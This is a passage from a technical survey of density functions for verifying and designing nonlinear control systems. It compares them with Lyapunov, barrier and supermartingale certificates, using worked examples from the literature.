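Then the trajectory from almost every initial state reaches the target in finite time without first entering the unsafe set or leaving X.

To see why, suppose that the initial states whose trajectories stay in X forever without reaching the target fill a positive volume. Their ρ-mass starts at some m > 0 and never falls below it. If M is the largest value of ρ in X, the set these states occupy as they move always has a volume of at least m/M. The production is at least some ε > 0 because the region is bounded and includes its edges, so the mass grows by at least εm/M per unit of time, without limit. But the mass can never exceed M times the volume of X, so these initial states must have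 zero volume. Almost every trajectory therefore either reaches the target or leaves X some other way, and the growth identity rules out the second possibility because ρ would have to fall to zero first.

The certificate does not guarantee safety after a trajectory reaches the target. It does not constrain the production inside the target, so a trajectory may pass through it and enter an unsafe state later.

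A weaker test proves only that at least one initial state leads to the target. Prajna's doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005), applies it to the same oscillator in a square with corners at (±3.5, ±3.5). The initial states form a thin strip near the top, and the thesis examines which of the other three sides they can reach. Prajna looked for a barrier certificate to prove that a side was unreachable and a density to prove that it was reachable. Whenever he found neither, he halved the strip. A single barrier certificate proved that the bottom is unreachable. One density showed that the right-hand side is reachable from the part of the strip with x₁ between −1.7 and 0, and another showed that the left-hand side is reachable from the part between −3.4 and −2.975. A single simulation can also show that a side is reachable, but a density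 also gives a set of initial states from which almost every trajectory reaches it.

### Almost every trajectory or all of them

Prajna notes that a reach-avoid certificate guarantees avoidance from every initial state, even though trajectories from some of them may never reach the target. In his example, ẋ = x on the interval from −5 to 5, the initial states lie between −1 and 1, and the target is the two end pieces where |x| ≥ 4. The constant density ρ = 1 satisfies the conditions, since its production is 1 and the target covers both ends. A trajectory from x = 0.001 takes about 8.3 time units to reach the target, and the one from x = 0 never does.

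Xue (2023), in *Reach-avoid Verification using Lyapunov Densities*, found a condition that removes the exceptions. He replaces positive production with

∇·(ρF) ≥ λρ

for a positive function λ. This is already weaker than the original condition, because it no longer requires positive production where ρ is zero or negative. The difference matters for a system with a rest state outside the target at which ∇·F is also zero. The production there is zero for every choice of ρ, so the original condition cannot hold, while Xue's can if ρ ≤ 0 at that state.

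If λ is also larger than ∇·F everywhere outside the target, then λ − ∇·F is at least some ε > 0, and the growth identity gives dρ/dt ≥ ερ. A positive ρ then grows exponentially along every trajectory until the trajectory reaches the target. Since ρ is at most M, the trajectory from x₀ must reach the target within time ln(M/ρ(x₀))/ε. In Prajna's example ∇·F is 1, so λ would have to exceed 1. At x = 0 the production is ρ, so Xue's condition fails for any ρ that is positive there, as it should, because a trajectory that starts at 0 stays at 0.

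Xue's own example is

ẋ = −0.5x − 0.5y + 0.5xy,  ẏ = −0.5y + 0.5,

with the unit disc as the safe region and two small discs inside it as the initial and target sets. The divergence of F is −1 + 0.5y, which is at most −0.5 there. A density of degree six satisfies the condition with λ = 0.001, so its value grows at a relative rate of at least 0.501 and every initial state reaches the target. When ∇·F is negative everywhere, λ need not even be positive, and Xue also found a density of degree six with λ = −0.499.

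### Switching and disturbances

Many controllers switch between modes at times that may depend on events the designer cannot predict. *Safe Reachability Verification of Nonlinear Switched Systems via a Barrier Density* (Kıvılcım, Karabacak and Wisniewski, 2020) uses a single ρ, called a common barrier density, that satisfies the reach-avoid conditions for the vector field of each mode. Since ρ is continuous, it does not jump at a switch, and between switches the growth identity for the active mode keeps it positive. The bound on the growth of mass also holds in every mode, so the order and timing of the switches do not matter as long as only finitely many occur in any finite time.

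In their example, both modes have ẋ₁ = x₂. The second equation is

ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂ + x₂³/27 in the first mode,
ẋ₂ = −3x₁/2 − x₂ + x₂³/9 in the second.

The region is a disc of radius 3 around the origin, and the target, the initial set and the unsafe set are discs of radius 0.5 around (0, 0), (1.5, 0) and (−0.7, −1). Kıvılcım and colleagues used sum-of-squares programming to find a common density of degree ten. They required ρ ≤ 0 in the ring between radius 3 and radius 3.5 to keep trajectories from leaving the region. They plotted trajectories for a system that repeatedly spends 0.4 time units in the first mode and 0.3 in the second, but the certificate covers any switching schedule.

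Their theorem guarantees only weak safe reachability, in which a set of initial states with zero volume may fail to reach the target or may enter the unsafe set. To strengthen this guarantee, they add the topological condition that the initial and unsafe sets each equal the closure of their interior, which excludes isolated points and extensions with zero thickness. They argue that if one trajectory reached an unsafe state, so would those from an open set of initial states near its starting point, violating weak safety.

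That argument works if the unsafe set is open, but it can fail if both sets contain their edges. Suppose every point in the plane moves right at speed 1. Let the initial set be the square with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the unsafe set the square with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The system is weakly safe because only trajectories from the top edge of the initial square reach the unsafe square. Both sets satisfy the topological condition, but it does not rule out those trajectories. The condition is unnecessary for a system with a barrier density, because the growth identity already proves avoidance for every initial state.

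Kıvılcım and colleagues also conclude from the topological condition that every initial state reaches the target. Prajna's example contradicts this. If its density instead falls smoothly from 1 at |x| = 4 to zero at |x| = 5 and stays zero beyond that, all their assumptions hold with no unsafe states, but the trajectory that starts at 0 still stays there. Proving that every initial state reaches the target requires something like Xue's condition on λ.

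Disturbances that vary continuously are another matter. In his thesis, Prajna wrote that it was unclear how to use densities for a worst-case analysis of them. For safety alone, Zheng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Data-Driven Safe Control using Density Functions*, give an answer. They add an unknown but bounded disturbance w to F and require

∇·(ρ(F + w)) − ρh > 0

for every state and every allowed w, where h is a function that is non-negative exactly on the unsafe set. Wherever ρ is zero, this reduces to dρ/dt > 0, whatever the disturbance is doing at that moment. A trajectory that starts with ρ ≥ 0 therefore never gets to the negative side, where the unsafe states are.

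The term with h makes the condition easier to satisfy where ρ is positive, since h is negative there and the production may be negative too. But ρ may already be negative at some safe states, where the term requires more production than before. For a fixed h, a density that satisfies the original strict inequality may therefore fail to satisfy the one from Zheng and colleagues, although they remark that it always does.

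### Must a safe system have a barrier certificate?

If a search for a barrier certificate fails, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe and have no certificate. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) proves that, under certain conditions, every safe system has a barrier certificate. The proof uses a density as evidence that a system is unsafe.

A graph with four nodes and arrows from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4 illustrates the idea. Node 1 is the initial state and node 4 is unsafe. A barrier certificate assigns a number to each node so that the numbers never rise along an arrow, but node 4 has a higher number than node 1. Finding the largest possible difference between those two numbers is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, and here the dual is to find a flow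 that enters at node 1, leaves at node 4 and is conserved everywhere else. If no barrier exists, duality guarantees such a flow, which traces a path to the unsafe node, 1 → 2 → 4. If the arrow between 2 and 4 is reversed, no such flow is possible and the difference can be arbitrarily large.

In a continuous system the flow becomes a density. Suppose that the system has no continuously differentiable barrier certificate B with ∇B·F ≤ 0 throughout X. The Hahn–Banach theorem, which separates convex sets in spaces of functions, then yields a non-negative ρ on X with

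∇·(ρF) = ψ₀ − ψᵤ,

where ψ₀ is one unit of supply spread over the initial set and ψᵤ is one unit of removal spread over the unsafe set. All three may be concentrated on curves or points, so Prajna and Rantzer extend Liouville's formula to measures. The formula then shows that the substance can only get from its source to its sink along a trajectory, and so some trajectory leads from an initial state to an unsafe one. A safe system must therefore have a barrier certificate.

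The theorem assumes that F is continuously differentiable and that X, the initial set and the unsafe set are all closed and bounded. It also assumes that some function B̃ strictly decreases along trajectories everywhere in X. Without this last condition, the Hahn–Banach theorem might give a density with no source and no sink, which can't be used to determine safety. An example is the density of a substance that sits at a rest state or circulates around a loop. The condition holds if every trajectory leaves a neighbourhood of X within some fixed time.

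Rest states in X violate this condition, and so do closed loops, since B̃ would have to return to its starting value after each round. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) likewise notes that a converse theorem of this type does not cover systems with a limit cycle. Prajna and Rantzer handle a rest state by removing a neighbourhood of it that trajectories either cannot leave or cannot enter, provided the neighbourhood contains no initial or unsafe states. For a system with a single, globally stable rest state and a Lyapunov function V, they take X to be the shell between two level sets of V and use V as B̃. Saddles are harder because they have no small neighbourhood of either kind. The oscillator above has two saddles and still has a barrier certificate of degree four, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

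*Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) replaces the condition on B̃ with robustness and proves that every robustly safe differential equation (roughly, one that stays safe under small enough disturbances) has a barrier certificate. It builds the certificate from a set of states that the system can reach in finite time. Neither theorem determines how complicated the certificate has to be, and Prajna warns that a search over polynomials can fail just because their degree is too low.

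## How do density functions compare with Lyapunov and barrier certificates?

A density function is large near the target and a Lyapunov function is small there, so a change of sign makes them easier to compare. Wherever ρ is positive, let V = −log ρ. The growth identity from the previous section then turns the divergence condition into

dV/dt < ∇·F,

while a Lyapunov function has to satisfy dV/dt < 0. Where the flow contracts volume, ∇·F is negative and V has to fall faster than an ordinary Lyapunov function. Where the flow expands volume, V may rise.

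In Rantzer's planar system with rest states at the origin and (2, 0), the density |x|⁻⁴ gives V = 4 ln|x|. V changes at the rate 4x₁ − 8, which is 4 less than the divergence, 4x₁ − 4, so the condition holds everywhere. Yet V rises wherever x₁ > 2 and stays constant at (2, 0). For the damped pendulum with its motor off, no finite V can keep falling fast enough along the trajectories that end at the upright rest state, so ρ must be zero along them.

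### Converting one certificate into the other

Rantzer gives a conversion in each direction. A function V that is positive away from the target yields a density ρ = V⁻ᵅ satisfying the divergence condition if, for some α > 0,

∇V·F < (1/α)(∇·F)V at almost every state.

Any Lyapunov function meets this condition where volume does not contract. Where volume contracts, V must decrease at a relative rate greater than |∇·F|/α, which is easier with a larger α. For F(x) = −x in n dimensions and V = |x|², the relative rate is 2 and the divergence is −n, so α must exceed n/2. The density |x|⁻²ᵅ also needs α > n/2 to have a finite integral outside the unit ball. In general, the conversion does not guarantee the integral condition, so it has to be checked separately.

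Sometimes no power works. Take ẋ₁ = −x₁, ẋ₂ = −x₂³ and V = |x|². On the x₂-axis, V decreases at the relative rate 2x₂², which tends to zero at the origin, while ∇·F is at most −1. The inequality therefore fails near the origin for every α. Another Lyapunov function for the same system,

W = x₁² + exp(−1/x₂²),

decreases at a relative rate of exactly 2. Since ∇·F is at least −4 in the unit disc, W⁻³ satisfies the divergence condition there. The obstacle was the choice of V.

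In the other direction, if ρ is positive, ∇·(ρF) > 0 and ∇·F ≤ 0 at every state other than the target, then V = 1/ρ decreases along every trajectory. The argument fails if the flow expands volume somewhere (∇·F > 0). For example, in the planar system, 1/ρ = |x|⁴ increases wherever x₁ > 2. The argument also fails if ρ is zero somewhere, as ρ must be for the pendulum.

A third kind of failure arises because Rantzer's convergence theorem lets production vanish on a set of zero volume. Monzón and Potrie, in *Local and global aspects of almost global stability*, give the example

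ẋ₁ = −x₁³, ẋ₂ = −x₁²x₂,

with ρ = |x|⁻⁶. The production is 2x₁²|x|⁻⁶, which is positive except on the x₂-axis, and every state on that axis is a rest state. Here 1/ρ never rises, but it does not decrease on the axis.

If none of these exceptions occurs, the density cannot exist if there is a second rest state, because production at a rest state is ρ∇·F, which would be at most zero. In such cases, the density adds little to what a Lyapunov function provides.

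### A barrier whose gain the system chooses

A similar comparison works for safety. Putting ρ = −B in the barrier condition ∇B·F ≤ −γB gives

∇ρ·F ≥ −γρ,

while the density condition ∇·(ρF) ≥ 0 is the same as

∇ρ·F ≥ −(∇·F)ρ.

A density for safety is therefore a barrier function with ∇·F in place of the gain γ. The gain limits how quickly the function may fall as the state approaches the unsafe set. An engineer can choose γ, but the closed-loop system determines ∇·F.

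This can make a large difference. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) considers ẋ = −x with the safe set x ≥ 0. No trajectory crosses 0, but a smooth function that is zero at 0 and positive just inside the set must decrease as trajectories approach 0. So no barrier certificate with gain zero exists, although h(x) = x works with gain 1. The density condition requires a gain of −1, which is stricter still. It holds with equality for ρ = 1/x, but this function is infinite at 0, where a barrier function would be zero.

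The modified density conditions in the previous section can be read as changes of gain. Xue's inequality ∇·(ρF) ≥ λρ has gain ∇·F − λ, which is negative if λ exceeds ∇·F. Setting λ = ∇·F − γ cancels the divergence and leaves only the ordinary barrier condition. Zheng and colleagues consider imposing the divergence condition everywhere unnecessarily conservative, and their extra term ρh raises the gain at safe states.

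Keeping the divergence has a practical advantage, according to *Control Density Function for Robust Safety and Convergence* by Moyalan, Narayanan and Vaidya (2024). At each state, they choose the smallest control input that satisfies a divergence inequality for a fixed ρ. This one constraint covers both avoiding obstacles and converging to the target, so they don't need a separate reference controller. But it contains the derivative of the control input with respect to the state, which they have to approximate, whereas a barrier condition uses only the input's value, not its derivative.

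Disturbances also affect a density condition through their divergence. Moyalan and colleagues assume bounds on both the size and the divergence of an unknown disturbance, and require a production of at least γρ, with γ large enough to cover both. For example, the disturbance ε sin(x/ε²) on the line is never larger than ε, but its divergence reaches 1/ε. When ε is small, this disturbance hardly affects a barrier condition, but its divergence can exceed a density's margin.

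### Why rotations need exceptions

Densities are most useful where exceptions to convergence are unavoidable, as they are when continuous feedback controls the orientation of a rigid body. Turning the body through 360 degrees about a fixed axis traces a loop of orientations that cannot be shrunk to a point within the space of rotations. If every trajectory converged to one stable orientation, the flow would carry this loop into a small ball around that orientation, where it could be shrunk to a point. So no continuous feedback law can make a stable orientation attract every other one.

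Vasconcelos and colleagues study an attitude observer, an algorithm that estimates a body's orientation from a gyroscope and from directions such as those of gravity and the Earth's magnetic field. Let R be the rotation that separates the estimate from the truth, so that R = I (the identity matrix) means no error. It changes according to

Ṙ = kR(Rᵀ − R) + RE,

where k > 0 is the observer's gain and E(t) is a skew-symmetric matrix of measurement noise. Without noise, the axis of the error stays fixed and its angle θ obeys θ̇ = −2k sin θ. Every error therefore shrinks to zero unless it is exactly a half-turn.

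The function V = ½‖R − I‖², which equals 4 sin²(θ/2), shows this too. It decreases at the rate 4k sin²θ, which is zero only at θ = 0 and θ = 180°. If noise adds an angular velocity of at most u, V is certain to decrease only where sin θ > u/(2k). For u = k/2, this holds for errors θ between 14.5° and 165.5°. Larger errors make up about 16% of all orientations by volume, and this argument alone does not show where trajectories that start there end up.

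The density ρ = ‖R − I‖⁻⁴ covers the missing region. Without noise, its production is 2kρ everywhere, including at half-turns, where the flow expands volume and V stops decreasing. Noise can reduce the production by at most 2uρ cot(θ/2), so the production stays positive wherever tan(θ/2) > u/k. For u = k/2, almost every trajectory therefore has an error of about 53° or less at some time. The Lyapunov function then shows that the error falls from there to about 14.5°.

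The two arguments fit together if u < √3·k. At this limit, the density brings the error down to 120°, exactly where V starts to decrease. The slides by Vasconcelos and colleagues state the same limit as ‖E‖ ≤ ε < √6·k, and prove that almost all trajectories converge to a ball around the identity with radius

√(4 − 4√(1 − ε²/(8k²))).

The noise must not depend on the state. Vasconcelos, Rantzer and colleagues point out in *Combination of Lyapunov Functions and Density Functions for Stability of Rotational Motion* (2009) that noise chosen in response to the current error can destabilise a trajectory that starts close enough to a half-turn.

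They also use densities locally, to show that almost no trajectory converges to an unwanted rest state. The density then has to be non-negative and integrable near that state, with positive production. Their example is a simplified observer that also estimates a constant gyroscope bias. A Lyapunov function V first proves that every trajectory approaches some rest state, and the density 1/V then rules out the unwanted ones for almost every initial state. Production at a rest state is ρ∇·F, so this local test requires volume to expand at the unwanted one. When volume does expand there, the constant density ρ = 1 would work just as well. The test cannot rule out the pendulum's upright position, because volume contracts there.

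### What a density alone does not prove

A trajectory cannot leave a region where a Lyapunov function is at most some constant, as long as the region is bounded and the function decreases throughout it. Regions where a density ρ is large have no such guarantee, because −log ρ may rise along a trajectory wherever the flow expands volume. A density therefore neither guarantees local stability nor limits how far a trajectory travels before it converges. Limiting that distance requires a Lyapunov function near the target, or a density that also satisfies the safety conditions.

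Rates need extra work too. If dV/dt ≤ −cV, the value of V on every trajectory falls at least as fast as e⁻ᶜᵗ. With a density, van Handel's bound on the time spent away from the target applies only to the integral over initial states, not to individual trajectories. In the noise-free observer, an error that starts an angle δ short of a half-turn needs

(1/(2k)) ln cot(δ/2)

time units to fall to 90°. For δ = 0.001 radians this is about 3.8/k, and each further factor of ten adds about 1.15/k. Anyone who can choose the initial state can therefore exceed any deadline by choosing one close enough to a half-turn, or prevent convergence altogether by choosing a half-turn exactly. Whether such states matter depends on how initial states arise. Zero volume means zero probability if they come from a probability density, but offers no protection against an adversary who can select them exactly.

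### Disturbances without a density

David Angeli's notion of almost-global input-to-state stability defines what a controller can still guarantee under disturbances when it unavoidably fails from some starting states. The target must be locally asymptotically stable without disturbances. For every bounded disturbance signal d(t), almost every trajectory must also eventually stay within a distance γ(‖d‖) of the target. Here ‖d‖ is the largest size of the signal, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0.

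Angeli's first criteria for this property used densities. But in *Stability Robustness in the Presence of Exponentially Unstable Isolated Equilibria*, Angeli and Praly (2011) observe that explicit smooth densities may not exist for most systems with saddles where volume contracts, and they prove the property without them. Their theorem requires a function that decreases everywhere except at rest states. Each unwanted rest state must be isolated and have a direction in which small deviations grow exponentially, and trajectories must stay bounded under bounded disturbances. The exceptional initial states then form a set of zero volume.

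The damped pendulum with a disturbing torque d meets these conditions. With the constants set to one, its energy E = ω²/2 − cos θ satisfies

dE/dt ≤ −E + 1 + d²/2,

so a bounded torque cannot increase the energy forever. When d = 0, the function E + εω sin θ decreases everywhere except at the two rest states, for any ε between 0 and 0.8. Near the upright position, deviations in one direction grow like e^(0.62t). It follows that, for any given torque signal, almost every initial state leads to motion around the hanging position, within a bound that depends on the size of the torque.

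The condition on exponential growth is necessary, as Angeli and Praly show with a system on the circle:

θ̇ = −sin³θ + d sin θ.

Without a disturbance, every trajectory except the one at θ = π converges to θ = 0. With a constant disturbance d = 0.01, every trajectory that starts within about 5.7° of θ = π converges to π instead. The density (1 − cos θ)⁻² satisfies Rantzer's conditions for the undisturbed system but does not prevent this, because its production falls to zero at θ = π and leaves no margin there. The attitude observer withstands noise because its density's production stays at 2kρ near the exceptional states.

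The set of exceptional initial states depends on the disturbance signal, so a disturbance that responds to the state can generally keep a trajectory exceptional. Angeli and Praly therefore describe the property as "purely open-loop". A proof of this kind covers wind gusts that don't depend on an aircraft's position, but not an opponent who watches the aircraft and reacts.

Angeli and Efimov (2015), in *Characterizations of Input-to-State Stability for Systems With Multiple Invariant Sets*, remove the exceptions by enlarging the target. Their set contains everything that undisturbed trajectories can approach in forward or backward time, including unstable rest states. If its separate parts are not linked in a cycle by trajectories, two statements are equivalent. One is that every trajectory ends up within a distance of the set that depends on the disturbance. The other is that a smooth V satisfies

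dV/dt ≤ −α(distance to the set) + γ(|d|),

with α and γ increasing from zero. For the pendulum, this guarantees that every trajectory ends up near one of the two rest states but not that it ends up near the hanging one.

### One function for stability and safety

A system can have a Lyapunov function and a barrier function that conflict because, at some state, no control input satisfies both functions' conditions. *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2025) proves that a strictly compatible pair exists exactly when a single function can certify both stability and safety.

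The safe set is closed and bounded, with the target in its interior. Compatibility means that at every point of the edge, some control input both makes the Lyapunov function fall and pushes the state strictly inwards. Away from the edge, only the Lyapunov condition has to hold. If the control also meets a mild condition near the target, there is a continuously differentiable function W that decreases along trajectories, is at most 1 on the safe set and nowhere else, and equals 1 on the set's edge.

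To construct W, Quartz and colleagues first combine suitable inputs from different regions into one policy. They take a Lyapunov function V for the resulting closed-loop system and follow the trajectory through each point x, forwards or backwards, to where it crosses the edge. W(x) is V(x) divided by the value of V at that crossing. For ẋ = −x with the safe interval from −2 to 1, the function V = x²/2 cannot describe the interval exactly, because its level sets are symmetric around 0. The construction gives W = x² on the right and W = x²/4 on the left, so W is 1 at both ends.

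The theorem takes the safe set as given. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* (2025) instead looks for a function that covers as many initial states as possible. *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation* (2026) extends this to systems with a control input. It adds up a running cost that grows without limit near the edge of the set, so the total along each trajectory identifies whether its initial state belongs to the set. A density at x also adds up contributions along trajectories, but from before they reach x rather than after.

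When W exists, it proves more than a density does, because it guarantees local stability and covers every safe initial state. But no W exists if there is an obstacle in the middle of the safe set. Because W decreases along trajectories, the flow would have to shrink the safe set to the target without leaving the set, which is impossible if the set has a hole. If a robot has to drive around a pillar, for example, any continuous policy that stays safe will fail to converge from some initial states. Moyalan and colleagues therefore require navigation only from almost every initial state.

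### Random noise

The disturbances so far have been arbitrary signals of bounded size. If the noise is random and can be arbitrarily large, a guarantee usually has to be a probability. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train neural certificates for systems of the form

dx = f(x, π(x)) dt + g(x) dw,

where w is Brownian motion and g now describes how noise enters. Their certificate V is non-negative, at most 1 on the initial set and at least β on the unsafe set. Outside the goal and unsafe sets, its expected rate of change has to be negative:

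∇V·f + ½ Σᵢⱼ (ggᵀ)ᵢⱼ ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ < 0.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected value never rises. If it is non-negative and starts at 1 or less, the probability that it ever reaches β is at most 1/β. The system therefore reaches the goal before the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − 1/β from every initial state. For β = 20, this probability is at least 95%.

Van Handel's density theorem, which applies when the noise vanishes at the target, may exclude a set of initial states with zero volume. The supermartingale certificate instead covers every initial state in the chosen set but allows each run a small chance of failure. Both conditions contain second derivatives, so Kong and colleagues avoid networks of rectified linear units, which are not twice differentiable.

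Kong and colleagues also train a policy together with its certificate. They divide the state space into cells and minimise upper bounds on how much the certificate's inequalities are violated in each cell, so a loss of zero proves that the inequalities hold everywhere. This works for up to five state variables. For systems with ten or more, they train on samples and guarantee, with high confidence, that the inequalities hold outside a small region whose location is unknown.

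Zheng and colleagues note that searching for a barrier function and a policy together is bilinear, because the unknown coefficients of one multiply those of the other. This makes the joint search harder to do by convex optimisation. The divergence condition for a density function ρ is linear in ρ and the product ρπ, where π is the policy, so it allows convex optimisation. However, a verifier has to bound the policy's derivatives as well as its values.

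| Certificate | Property proved | Exceptions | Derivatives needed | Joint search with the policy | Treatment of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | Stability and convergence | None in the certified region | First derivatives of V | Not convex in general | Strict decrease leaves a margin; trajectories end near the target |
| Barrier certificate | Avoidance of unsafe states | None | First derivatives of B | Not convex in general | Inequality must hold for every allowed disturbance |
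| Density function for convergence | Convergence, without local stability | Initial states of zero volume | First derivatives of ρ, the dynamics and the policy | Convex in ρ and ρπ | Needs a margin in production; exceptions depend on the disturbance signal |
| Density function for reach-avoid | Arrival at a target without first entering the unsafe set | Zero volume for arrival, none for avoidance | First derivatives of ρ, the dynamics and the policy | Convex in ρ and ρπ | Needs a margin that also covers the disturbance's divergence |
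| Joint Lyapunov–barrier function | Stability, convergence and avoidance | None in the safe set | First derivatives of W | Not convex in general | Strict inequalities leave a margin, including at the edge of the safe set |
| Supermartingale certificate | Arrival before entering the unsafe set, with probability at least 1 − 1/β | No initial states, but each run may fail with probability up to 1/β | First and second derivatives of V | Joint neural training, not convex | Random noise is part of the inequality |

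## Why can a controller and its density be computed together?

Verifying a given controller only requires finding a certificate, because F is fixed, but designing a controller requires finding the policy too. If u(x) is the control input that the policy chooses, then F = f + gu, and the Lyapunov condition contains the product of two unknowns, ∇V and u. As a result, the average of two solutions (V₁, u₁) and (V₂, u₂) is not always a solution.

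The divergence condition also contains a product, ρu, but u appears nowhere else. If ψ now stands for ρu, the condition becomes

∇·(ρf + gψ) > 0,

which is linear in the pair (ρ, ψ). Any weighted average of two solutions is again a solution, so the solutions form a convex set, and a solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum. The policy is then u = ψ/ρ.

The substance picture explains why this works. Suppose two policies each carry their own substance to the target. Pour the substances together, and their densities, flows and production rates all add up. Dividing the total flow by the total density gives a single velocity at each state, which the blended policy

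u = (ρ₁u₁ + ρ₂u₂)/(ρ₁ + ρ₂)

produces. At each state, the policy with the higher density has more influence.

### Two policies with no Lyapunov path between them

Rantzer illustrates the difference with a system that Praly and Prieur suggested:

ẋ₁ = (u − 3x₁ + 3x₂)x₂²/|x|²,  ẋ₂ = u.

On the horizontal axis ẋ₁ is zero, so the state moves only if u is not. A continuous policy that stabilises the origin must therefore keep the same sign along the whole positive half of the axis, since a zero would create a second rest state. Two policies manage this with opposite signs:

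- u₁ = x₁ − 2x₂, with the Lyapunov function V₁ = x₁² + x₂² − x₁x₂,
- u₂ = −3x₁ − 6x₂, with the Lyapunov function V₂ = x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂.

On the half-axis, V changes at the rate (∂V/∂x₂)u, so a control input can make V decrease there only if ∂V/∂x₂ is nonzero. This derivative equals −x₁ for V₁ and x₁ for V₂, so at (1, 0) it goes from −1 to 1 along any continuous path from V₁ to V₂. Some function on the path must therefore have ∂V/∂x₂ = 0 at (1, 0), and no control input can make that function decrease there. The average of V₁ and V₂, x₁² + x₂², is one such function.

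The densities ρ₁ = V₁⁻ᵅ and ρ₂ = V₂⁻ᵅ have no such gap between them. Both satisfy the convergence conditions if α is large enough, for example α = 4. (F is not differentiable at the origin, but Rantzer's proof requires differentiability only away from the origin, as long as |F|/|x| stays bounded.) For every mixture of the two, almost every trajectory therefore converges.

With a mixture of three parts ρ₁ to one part ρ₂, every point on the horizontal axis is a rest state, because the two densities are equal there and u = ¾x₁ − ¾x₁ = 0. No Lyapunov function can strictly decrease at these points. But close to the axis the blended policy is approximately u = 3x₂, which pushes the state away from the axis, and almost every trajectory still reaches the origin.

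Averaging the policies with the same fixed weights would not work because it gives u = −3x₂, which pulls the state onto the x₁-axis and leaves it there. For example, a trajectory from (1, 1) ends at about (0.61, 0). The density weights prevent this because, to the right of the origin, ρ₁ is larger above the axis, where u₁ pushes up, and ρ₂ is larger below it, where u₂ pushes down.

### Searching over polynomials

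A computer can only search over finitely many unknowns. Prajna, Parrilo and Rantzer (2004), in *Nonlinear Control Synthesis by Convex Optimization*, used sum-of-squares programming for this. Huang, Camlibel and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven stabilization of polynomial systems using density functions*, adopt their form of the density and policy,

ρ = a/bᵅ,  u = c/a,

where a, b and c are polynomials, a is positive everywhere, and b is positive except at the target, where it is zero. Thus ψ = c/bᵅ, and multiplying the divergence condition by bᵅ⁺¹ leaves a polynomial inequality:

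b∇·(af + gc) − α∇b·(af + gc) > 0.

The search then has four steps.

1. Choose b and α so that the integral condition holds. The left-hand side is now linear in the unknown coefficients of a and c.
2. Choose the degrees of a and c, with c(0) = 0 so that the target stays a rest state.
3. Replace each inequality with a sum-of-squares condition, leaving a small positive margin. A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when p = zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials and Q, called a Gram matrix, is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues.
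4. Solve for the coefficients and Gram matrices together. This is a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex problem.

One of the examples from Huang and colleagues is small enough to check by hand:

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = x₁² + u.

They choose b = x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)², α = 4 and a constant a, and allow c to be quadratic. The solver returns

u = −0.99x₁ − 1.72x₂ − x₁².

The last term cancels the nonlinearity. With a scaled to 1, the left-hand side of the polynomial inequality is

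4.48x₁² + 2.24x₁x₂ + 4.04x₂² ≈ 4.48(x₁ + 0.25x₂)² + 3.76x₂²,

which is positive away from the origin. The density b⁻⁴ therefore proves that almost every trajectory converges.

Using a density makes the search for a policy convex, and once the policy is fixed, the search for a Lyapunov function is convex too. Huang and colleagues find V = 3.02x₁² + 2.16x₁x₂ + 1.61x₂², which proves that the trajectories not covered by the density also converge.

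However, someone has to guess b, because treating it as unknown would bring back products of unknowns. A poor guess can exclude good solutions. For instance, the mixture for the Praly–Prieur system has the denominator (V₁V₂)⁴, so a search with b = V₁ could not find it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the denominator can be difficult in high dimensions.

### A boat on a river

The same substitution applies to the safety theorem. But there ρ has to pass through zero somewhere between the initial and unsafe sets, where u = ψ/ρ becomes infinite unless ψ is zero too. Rantzer and Prajna solve this problem with the extra condition

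|ψ| ≤ cρ,

which limits the control input to |u| ≤ c and is still convex. It also rules out negative values of ρ, so ρ has to be exactly zero throughout the unsafe set. No polynomial can do that without being zero everywhere, so Rantzer and Prajna stored the values of ρ and ψ on a grid instead.

Their example is a boat that drifts downstream and can only steer sideways:

ẋ = 1 + 0.125 cos(0.5x) − 0.125 sin(0.5y),  ẏ = u,  |u| ≤ 1.

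The boat starts within 0.3 of the point (0.5, 6) and must stay between two winding banks, y = 2 sin x + 4 and y = 2 sin x + 6. It has to cut corners rather than follow the middle of the channel, because the middle has a slope of up to 2 and the boat's course is never steeper than about 1.3.

The grid has a spacing of 0.1 and just over 10,000 points. Rantzer and Prajna approximated derivatives by differences between neighbouring points, which turned the conditions into a linear program. They then interpolated the policy between grid points. Their plotted trajectories stay in the channel, but the calculation does not bound the errors between grid points, so the computed ρ is still an unproven candidate.

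There is a further gap. Rantzer and Prajna state that the bound on ψ prevents trajectories from leaving the region where ρ is positive. That follows from the growth identity if the divergence of F stays bounded, but limiting u does not limit its derivatives. Suppose the river flows to the right at speed 1 towards a wedge-shaped pier, |y| ≤ x, whose tip is at the origin. With r² = x² + y², take

- ρ = r³ and ψ = 3yr² upstream of the tip, where x ≤ 0,
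- ρ = (y² − x²)^(3/2) and ψ = ±3ρ, with the sign of y, on either side of the pier,
- ρ = ψ = 0 inside the pier.

Both functions are continuously differentiable and satisfy every condition with c = 3. Upstream, the policy is u = 3y/r, which steers a boat away from the centre line. A boat exactly on the centre line doesn't steer and hits the tip, but all other boats miss the pier. A proof for every initial state therefore needs an extra condition, such as an upper bound on the divergence of F.

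### Moving densities with a matrix

Another approach uses data to learn how the system moves densities. If h is the density of initial states, the transfer operator Pₜ (also called the Perron–Frobenius operator) maps h to the density of states a time t later. This operator is linear even when the system is nonlinear. Each state moves independently of the others, so a mixture of two initial densities becomes the same mixture of the two later densities.

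Adding up the moving density over all times gives the density built earlier from a chosen production rate, which is now h:

ρ = ∫₀^∞ Pₜh dt,  with ∇·(ρF) = h,

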